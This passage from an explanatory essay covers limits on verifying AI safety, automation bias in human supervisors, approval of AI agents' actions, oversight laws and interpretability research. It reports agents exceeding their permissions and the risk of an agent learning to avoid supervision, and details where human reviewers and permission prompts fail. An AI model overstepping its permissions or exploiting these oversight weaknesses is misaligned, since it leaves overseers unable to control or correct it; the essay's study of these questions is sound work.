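The theorem applies only if a safety guarantee has to cover finite machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed finite system at one moment is possible in principle. He thinks the wider guarantee is necessary because a general AI that rewrites its own code might become any of those machines, and no algorithm can determine in advance, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a self-modifying system once and then leave it alone. Its operators could instead check each new version before letting it start, provided that the check is practical and the system cannot install a new version on its own.

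### What the check costs

Whether they can do it in practice depends on how much time and memory a check takes. The four-word network from the beginning is small enough to show where the difficulty comes from. For an input (x, y), its activation is the pair x + y and −x + 2y, and its score is the first number minus the second. We can add the usual rule that turns negative numbers into zero, and ask whether any input with x and y between 0 and 3 could score below −4.

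There are infinitely many such inputs but only two cases. If −x + 2y is negative, the rule replaces it with 0, and the score is x + y, which is never below 0. Otherwise the score is 2x − y, which is lowest at (0, 3), where it equals −3. So no input scores below −4. Each unit that applies the rule is either on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion for 30 units. Within each combination, the network is linear arithmetic, which computers handle quickly.

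Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, studied the general version of this question, which asks whether any input that meets given linear conditions leads a network with units of this kind to an output that meets others. They repaired flaws in earlier proofs and showed that the problem is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. A problem is in NP if someone with the right clue can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the clue is which units are on. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for one would give such a method for every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange also note that polynomial time is enough if the number of on-off units has a fixed limit.

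Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. coNP is the counterpart of NP, and in it one counterexample, here a dangerous input, is enough to refute a claim. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy, a rule for choosing outputs, that is safe only if the formula is true under every assignment of its variables. It assumes a class of systems flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no function on a given set of inputs, and it counts a system as safe only if no input leads to harm. In a plain-language summary, Yao interprets coNP-completeness as meaning that a check could take longer than the age of the universe, but coNP-completeness alone does not give a running time.

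Computer scientists used to fill that gap with an extra assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under this hypothesis, the worst-case time for solving a satisfiability problem grows exponentially. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions that each involve three variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. According to the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), its running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. For a million variables √log n is about 3.7, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of that order. The running time is still astronomical, but it grows more slowly than any true exponential.

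Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that the new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time methods remains open. Calling network verification NP-complete therefore means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, not that the problem needs exponential time. The faster method for 3-SAT may not speed up network verification as much, since translating a network into logical conditions can make the problem much longer. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), though he thinks much more efficient computing may follow.

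*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a result about transformers, the networks behind most language models, that does not depend on the hypothesis. Deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all, or whether two transformers accept the same inputs, is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and its hardest problems, which include these two, provably have no polynomial-time method. They are this hard because a small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with the transformer's size, and the shortest input it accepts may be about that long. For N = 5 that is about four billion tokens, and for N = 9 it is a number with 155 digits.

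The theorem concerns a simplified transformer, in which each position draws on exactly one other position at a time, and it allows inputs of any length. Actual language models can take only a limited number of tokens at once. With such a limit, anyone who finds a dangerous input can show that it is dangerous by running the model on it, so the problem is again of the NP and coNP kind.

Großmann describes all of these as worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. They prove that some networks are hard to check but leave open whether trained networks are among them.

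### Tests that can be wrong

The mathematics proves that no test can take any program, always give an answer and always be right. This limits people's ability to predict what a system will do, but it does not prove that they cannot control advanced AI. It affects their ability to stop a system only when they must foresee the harm to stop it in time, and they can still steer development towards designs they can check.

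They can also accept a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a system fails on one case in a thousand. The chance that it passes 3,000 randomly chosen cases is about 5%, so passing them all is good evidence that the failure rate is lower. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or complexity. Yao claims that verification stays coNP-complete even when some error is allowed, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest possible nonzero failure rate. For a system with 40 yes-or-no inputs, that means a tolerance of less than one in a trillion, which doesn't allow failure on even one input combination.

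A better objection to sampling, from Yao, is that a capable system with bad aims would search for the exceptional cases, so situations that are rare in a random sample could become common in use. Rare failures also add up. By Yao's calculation, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions would do so about every 11.6 days. And for any finite set of tests, some system passes all of them and fails elsewhere, though experiments are needed to find out whether training would produce one.

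These limits apply to human checkers as well as programs. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, and a human inspector who follows any definite procedure is subject to the same theorems as a program. Using a more powerful AI as the overseer does not remove the limits either. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. That follows only if the supervisor has to judge every system it might be given. The checker for the dam is short enough for a person to read in full, and it can vet programs far more complicated than itself, as long as its owner accepts that it will reject many of them.

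## How well do people supervise automated systems?

The theorems limit every checker, but people who supervise machines usually fail for more ordinary reasons. Wiener feared that fast machines would leave supervisors too little time to step in. Later experiments found that people often fail even when they have enough time and the right information.

One cause of poor supervision is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to question it. Someone may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning (an omission error) or follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it (a commission error).

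### Missed warnings and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, even though they knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

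The aid still raised the students' overall accuracy from about 84% to about 89%, but it made them worse at catching the aid's own failures, the ability that matters for control.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must check every instruction or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with the usual training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

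Drivers can also crash while looking straight at a hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a study for Volvo Cars, tested 106 drivers on a track. After 30 minutes of highly reliable assisted driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

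Experts do better than students, but not by as much as one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real systems make far fewer mistakes and no patient's health depended on these readings, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in hospitals.

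Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Such errors may therefore not be entirely due to the advice coming from a machine.

### Cognitive surrender

A pilot can check a flight aid against a gauge, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only their own reasoning to check the answer against. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested 1,372 people on questions designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

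In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a laboratory, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it, by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale.

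Using the chatbot can still raise people's average score. If it is right a fraction p of the time and people keep using it in the same way, they will get 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) per cent of the answers right. That exceeds 45.8 per cent whenever p is above about 0.36, so even a chatbot that is wrong half the time raises the average score. Deferring to it can therefore be sensible for someone who only wants more right answers. But a supervisor has to catch the wrong answers, so following four in five of them is a poor result.

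The experiments also recorded only participants' answers, so some who accepted a wrong answer may have considered the chatbot's short explanation and found it convincing, rather than accepting the answer without thought. Motivation made a difference. When participants earned money for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right, they rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% otherwise. Time pressure lowered accuracy among people who regularly used the chatbot. When it was wrong, they got only 12% of questions right with a limit of 30 seconds per question, compared with 20% without the limit.

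### Are two heads better than one?

Many organisations keep a person in charge of an AI system because they expect the pair to do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

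When the task was to choose between fixed options, pairs of a person and an AI did worse than the better partner alone (effect size −0.27). They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (0.19), but that estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero. Which partner was better alone mattered more than the kind of task. Pairs outperformed both partners when the person was better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

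Two experiments in the 2024 analysis show the difference clearly because they used equally accurate AI and the same interface. The table also includes a trial from Sánchez's review, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
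| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. For example, someone who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species. But people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the program, and will often overrule it when it is right. If this is correct, people will add less by correcting individual answers as AI systems overtake them at more tasks.

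Newer evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The confidence interval overlaps with that of the earlier analysis, so the problem has not clearly grown. The agents may have missed or misread some studies, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

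Two papers give reasons to be less pessimistic about these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer negative result, however, makes it harder to read that as a lasting improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that most of the original experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. People and AI together did somewhat better in experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence is tentative.

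An average score also counts every mistake equally. A supervisor who wrongly overrules an AI on ten hotel reviews but prevents one catastrophe would lower the score and still be worth employing. However, the experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume that people will be more alert to rare disasters than to ordinary mistakes.

### Approving what an agent does

Supervising an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, means judging a stream of actions. Programmers face this problem when they review AI-written code. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests. It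 also cites work reporting that developers skip critical review and rate AI-written code as safer than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. These findings suggest that automation bias affects programmers too, but don't show how many faults a careful senior engineer would catch.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives more direct figures on permission prompts, in which an agent waits for a person to approve its next step. Participants who decided case by case approved 40% (96 of 238) of the actions they saw that went beyond what the agent should have done. In an initial sample of 94 participants, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval.

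Outside the laboratory, people approve 97% of permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. But the website Hyrax reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

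Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because the classifier is part of the "auto mode" it now uses by default instead of manual approval. The catch rate also doesn't count the safe commands the classifier blocked. Even so, the gap is large enough that the human reviewers look like a weak safeguard in this setting.

Poor supervision is partly the fault of the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the file contains.

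People stop reading an agent's actions because reviewing them all takes too long. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 8 hours and 20 minutes without a break, and a second agent doubles that. At five seconds each, the review would take under an hour and a half, but nobody can read an unfamiliar script in five seconds. The person could instead check a random tenth of the actions in 50 minutes, but any one harmful action would then have a 90% chance of going unreviewed, however attentive the reviewer is.

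### Where people help, and what helps people

Some combinations of people and machines work very well. Sánchez describes a randomised Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in more than 105,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Reading workload was 44% lower with AI support, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit people because the program points to a particular spot that a radiologist can check quickly. Checking a whole diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one.

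The benefit still depends on what the program flags. In one study, ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it and 39% when they worked with it, the same omission error that Skitka found in students. People may also lose skills they seldom use. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, though a change in patients or season could explain part of the fall. Airlines have long had the same worry. According to The Straits Times, they encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then and train them in how automation can fail.

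Training needs to be fairly specific to help. Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after learning about those errors, but 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The physician study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

Changing the task itself looks more promising. In test-track experiments related to Volvo's, no driver crashed when an automated system asked the driver to take over before the same kind of obstacle appeared. The request made it clear that the driver had to act, which seeing the obstacle had not. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. Users may simply have more opinions about plans, but a plan is also something they can judge. In the 2026 meta-analysis,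 pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the division may not have caused the improvement.

### Agents that learn when to ask

If people cannot attend to everything, it makes sense to save their attention for the steps that need it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, the agent either acts alone ("play") or defers ("ask"), and the person either lets it proceed ("trust") or checks ("oversee"). The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Both players lose points for a safety violation, and a few for each unnecessary question or check.

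Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent's preference for acting alone instead of asking cannot hurt the person. The game's value to the person is the sum of a term shared with the agent and a term that depends only on the agent's behavior. If the agent gains by acting alone, the shared term rises, so the person cannot end up worse off as long as the other term does not fall. The designer has to build this condition into the costs and penalties, and the proof does not show that an arbitrary agent will satisfy it.

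In a simple test, an agent had to cross a grid where lava had appeared after its training. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but knew nothing about the route, and whenever it intervened, it chose a safe move at random. Together, they learned to reach the goal while avoiding the lava completely. So an overseer much less capable than the agent can still be useful, as long as it recognises danger.

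The main experiment used realistic office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions don't say for how long. On tasks held back from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and only 3.9% of safe ones. If it performed equally well on the 1,000 daily actions above, and 50 of them were risky, it would ask about 50 times at risky steps and 37 times at safe ones. At 30 seconds each, these reviews would take about 43 minutes, compared with more than eight hours to review every action. The agent would fail to ask about a risky action roughly once every three days.

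A real reviewer might not do as well, because the "human" in this experiment was also a language model, trained alongside the agent. It checked 99.8% of risky steps and did not tire. The agent had also learned from tasks whose risky steps the researchers had already marked. Most importantly, the person in this game can intervene only when the agent asks. The design therefore helps keep a cooperative agent from overwhelming its supervisor, but offers little protection against one that fails to recognise a danger or has learned to avoid supervision.

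### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers have often answered worries about AI by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also remain aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

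Under the Act, adopted in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The evidence supports some of these requirements better than others. Learning about automation bias reduced one kind of error in Skitka's experiment but not the other. Students working in pairs did no better than those working alone, but each pair shared a task, and two people who check a match separately may do better. A stop button is useful only to someone who knows when to press it, and having a brake did not ensure that the Volvo drivers used it in time.

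Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that requiring oversight can do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can adopt it on the grounds that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that official.

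Madeleine Clare Elish calls the official's position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, she wrote in a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, the human may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. A reviewer who approved the one harmful command among 1,000 would be in this position.

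It may still be right to hold a person responsible for an automated system. The National Law Review notes that American financial firms must already name the people who supervise their automated systems, and it recommends the same for highly autonomous AI. This supervisor would have the authority to pause the system and would understand it well enough to know when to do so. A supervisor who meets both conditions has a strong reason to find problems early, but one who doesn't will take the blame for failures they had little control over.

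Green proposes that institutions be required to justify relying on human oversight of an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review its case. An agency that wanted officials to approve an AI agent's actions would first have to measure how many harmful actions they catch, both at the start of the day and after hundreds of approval prompts.

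## Must people use an algorithm to understand a large model?

Someone who has to approve an agent's actions would do the job better if they understood the model behind it, because they could save their attention for the kinds of action it tends to get wrong. One common argument holds that nobody can gain this understanding without the help of another program:

1. A large model has too many parts for people to read.
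2. Its parts do not match concepts one to one, so reading a single part tells a person little.
3. No designer's notes exist, because no designer chose the parts.
4. Developers change and replace models faster than people can study them.
5. So only automated tools are practical.

The four premises are broadly true of today's largest models. Whether they justify the conclusion depends on what the tools have to do and whether people can find out what they want to know another way.

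### Too many parts to read

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used a program to extract about 34 million features from the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. To name a feature, a person would look at passages of text that activate it and work out what they have in common. At five minutes per feature, naming them all would take about 2.8 million hours, or some 1,400 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

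Naming every feature by hand would be very expensive but possible, since a company could hire 1,400 people and finish in a year. Most of the work would remain, because the names do not show how the features affect one another. The features form about 578 trillion pairs, and a person who spent one second on each would need 80 million working years. Most pairs probably have little to do with each other, but finding the ones that do requires a program.

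Both sums apply to someone who wants to understand the whole model. A person with a narrower question, for example how the model chooses between "is" and "are", needs to read only the parts that affect that choice. A program may have to find those parts, but there may be few enough for a person to read.

The lack of designer's notes makes a large model slower to understand, but it doesn't determine whether people or algorithms should do the work. Anatomists had no such notes on the heart, and they learned what its valves do by observation and experiment.

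### More features than dimensions

One reason a network's parts don't match concepts is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer that produces n numbers has n dimensions, so at most n directions in it can be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring one feature also partly measures others.

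In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied this in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of features f into a shorter list x = Wf, then estimates the original list as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b). The columns of W are the features' directions, b is a set of corrections learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most features were usually zero, the trained networks stored more features than they had dimensions. The directions formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons.

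Five features can fit into two dimensions if their directions form a pentagon, with each direction 72 degrees from the next. Suppose the features are topics that a text can be about, and the correction is −0.31 for every topic.

| Topic | Direction | Overlap with rain | Result for a text about rain | Result for a text about rain and chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
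| Tax | 0.31, 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Chess | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Opera | −0.81, −0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Soup | 0.31, −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

A text about rain puts the numbers (1, 0) in the layer. Tax and soup overlap with rain, so each gets a false reading of 0.31. The correction removes these false readings but also lowers the reading for rain from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same tradeoff more generally, in which a network with sparse features can suppress small interference but shrinks the true values in doing so.

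A text about both rain and chess puts the sum of their directions, (0.19, 0.59), in the layer. This sum has an overlap of 0.62 with tax but only 0.19 with rain and with chess. After the correction, only tax is left, though the text never mentions it. But if each topic turns up independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about one text in a thousand, so the layer can hold five topics instead of two with very few errors.

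A person learns little from the layer's first number, because all five topics affect it and 0.31 could mean tax or soup. To tell which, they would have to know the five directions. In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand, so a program has to search for them.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures crowding in these toy networks as the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of dimensions. The pentagon has five directions of length 1 in two dimensions, so it holds 2.5 features per dimension. Features are harder to recover when many are active at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. Doubling the number of topics per text would take nearly four times the width.

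*Toy Models of Superposition* warned that it was very unclear how much of this applied to real networks, and later work suggests that individual neurons in those networks are more useful than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice between a singular and a plural verb, kept the neurons that contributed most and replaced the rest with their average activations.

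About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The set was as small as one built from extracted features. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used each layer's outputs, which mix its neurons together and required sets about 100 times larger.

A weaker version of the second premise still holds. A neuron that helps choose a verb in one sentence may do something unrelated in another, so a short list of neurons is not yet a list of concepts. But a person could spend five minutes on each of 200 neurons and finish in under 17 hours.

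### Measuring and interpreting

Arora and colleagues needed a program to find the neurons, but the program did not explain them. It is a measuring tool, meaning that it carries out a fixed calculation, such as searching for directions or counting how often a feature is active, and returns numbers or a selection of parts. An interpreting tool produces the explanation itself, as when a language model reads the passages in which a feature is active and writes "mentions of rain".

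Other people can repeat a measurement and know exactly what the program calculated, even if the result is inaccurate or irrelevant. An interpretation may be fluent but false, and if a large language model wrote it, nobody can fully trace how the model arrived at it.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used both kinds of tool to study single weights. First, a program set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text and recorded how much its prediction changed at every token. It then selected the places that accounted for 90% of the total change. For one weight, these clustered around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

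A language model then read the selected passages and proposed up to 100 rules for where the weight matters, each with a one-line description. The researchers kept the best rule and counted the weight as interpretable only if that rule also worked on new text.

They tried this on two models trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes the remaining weights easier to study. In these, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The program could delete a weight and record the effect in all four models, but it was usually impossible to find a short rule that described it. Some weights may matter in too many unrelated places for any short description to fit.

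Scale and superposition are strong reasons to use measuring tools, because nobody can find overlapping directions by eye or delete millions of parts one at a time by hand. They are weaker reasons to use interpreting tools, because people can often write the explanation themselves once a program has narrowed the search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that a sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights. If it had 50,000, a person could spend five minutes on each and finish in about two working years, so a small team could do it in months. An interpreting tool is nearly indispensable only when people want a description of everything in a much larger model, or want the description quickly.

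### When the model changes before anyone has finished

If a company replaced its model every two months, the 1,400 people naming features would be six versions behind when they finished. They could reuse some of their work if the new models resembled the old one, but they would have to check where it still applied.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes how using AI in AI research could make the problem worse. The results might be harder for people to understand, for instance because they use new mathematics. Companies might employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. Those who remain might do less research themselves and lose the detailed knowledge of code and systems needed to spot errors. The computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West also warned in 2026 of a widening gap in understanding.

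The best argument for automated interpretation tools is that people who have only a week to study a model cannot write thousands of explanations. But researchers who let a program write the explanations may lose the skill they need to recognise a bad one. Developers also decide how often to replace their models, so they could wait until people had studied the current one.

### Models that people can read

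In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) opposes building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, at least where the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation of such a model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then compute exactly what the model computes, and people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when.

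Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program used in the American justice system to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. According to Rudin, three if-then rules based only on age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If people mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

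Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than changing methods, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data.

An algorithm found the three rules about re-arrest by searching the data, but people can understand the rules without one. So the word "only" in the conclusion is wrong for many programs that make important decisions. But Rudin's claim is strongest for data that already comes in meaningful categories, such as age or number of arrests. A language model's input is a string of tokens, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can continue any text.

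In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models themselves easier to understand. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and used a program to remove every part that a task did not need. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

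One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double marks. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then carried the type of mark forward to the end of the quotation. The researchers used a program to take the measurements, but they interpreted three circuits like this by hand, which took roughly a day each.

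These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people might need automated interpretability to understand them. Alternatively, capable models may perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case an interpreting program could not provide one either.

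The company Guide Labs has built a larger readable model, Steerling-8B, at a much lower cost. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion weights and a "concept module" just before its output. The module splits the last activation into three parts: a sum of named concepts, a sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned in training, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is the sum of the scores from these three parts.

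For example, suppose the token "goal" gets a score of 4.0, with 2.0 from the concept "football", 0.5 from other named concepts, 1.2 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. A person can see that removing the football term from this sum would lower the score to 2.0. The model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, so a person could read the named ones in a minute or two.

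On average, the concept module contributes 87.6% of the size of a token's score. This includes unnamed concepts, so people cannot necessarily put that much of the prediction into words. In the example above, the concept module would contribute 92.5%, but the named concepts would account for only 62.5%.

The module also explains only the last step. A user may learn that "football" raised the score of "goal" without learning how the earlier layers detected football. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn that a concept may carry more information than its name suggests. For example, a concept called "sports" may also encode gender.

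The table gives average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and two models from Meta. The first column covers seven benchmarks, and the second covers six for versions of the models further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Steerling-8B performs well below Llama 3, but interpretability may not account for the whole gap. In the comparison made before instruction training, the other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. They found that the module reduced performance slightly, and that this loss did not grow as they used more computing power. This is encouraging, although they left the remainder in the model because removing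 it reduced capability too much.

The researchers could read a concept in the model but could not, at first, easily control it. When they tried to steer the model by strengthening a concept inside it, the text became less fluent, and roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combined fluency with the presence of the concept, steering scored 1.02, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Steering reached 1.15 only after additional training that included responding to steering.

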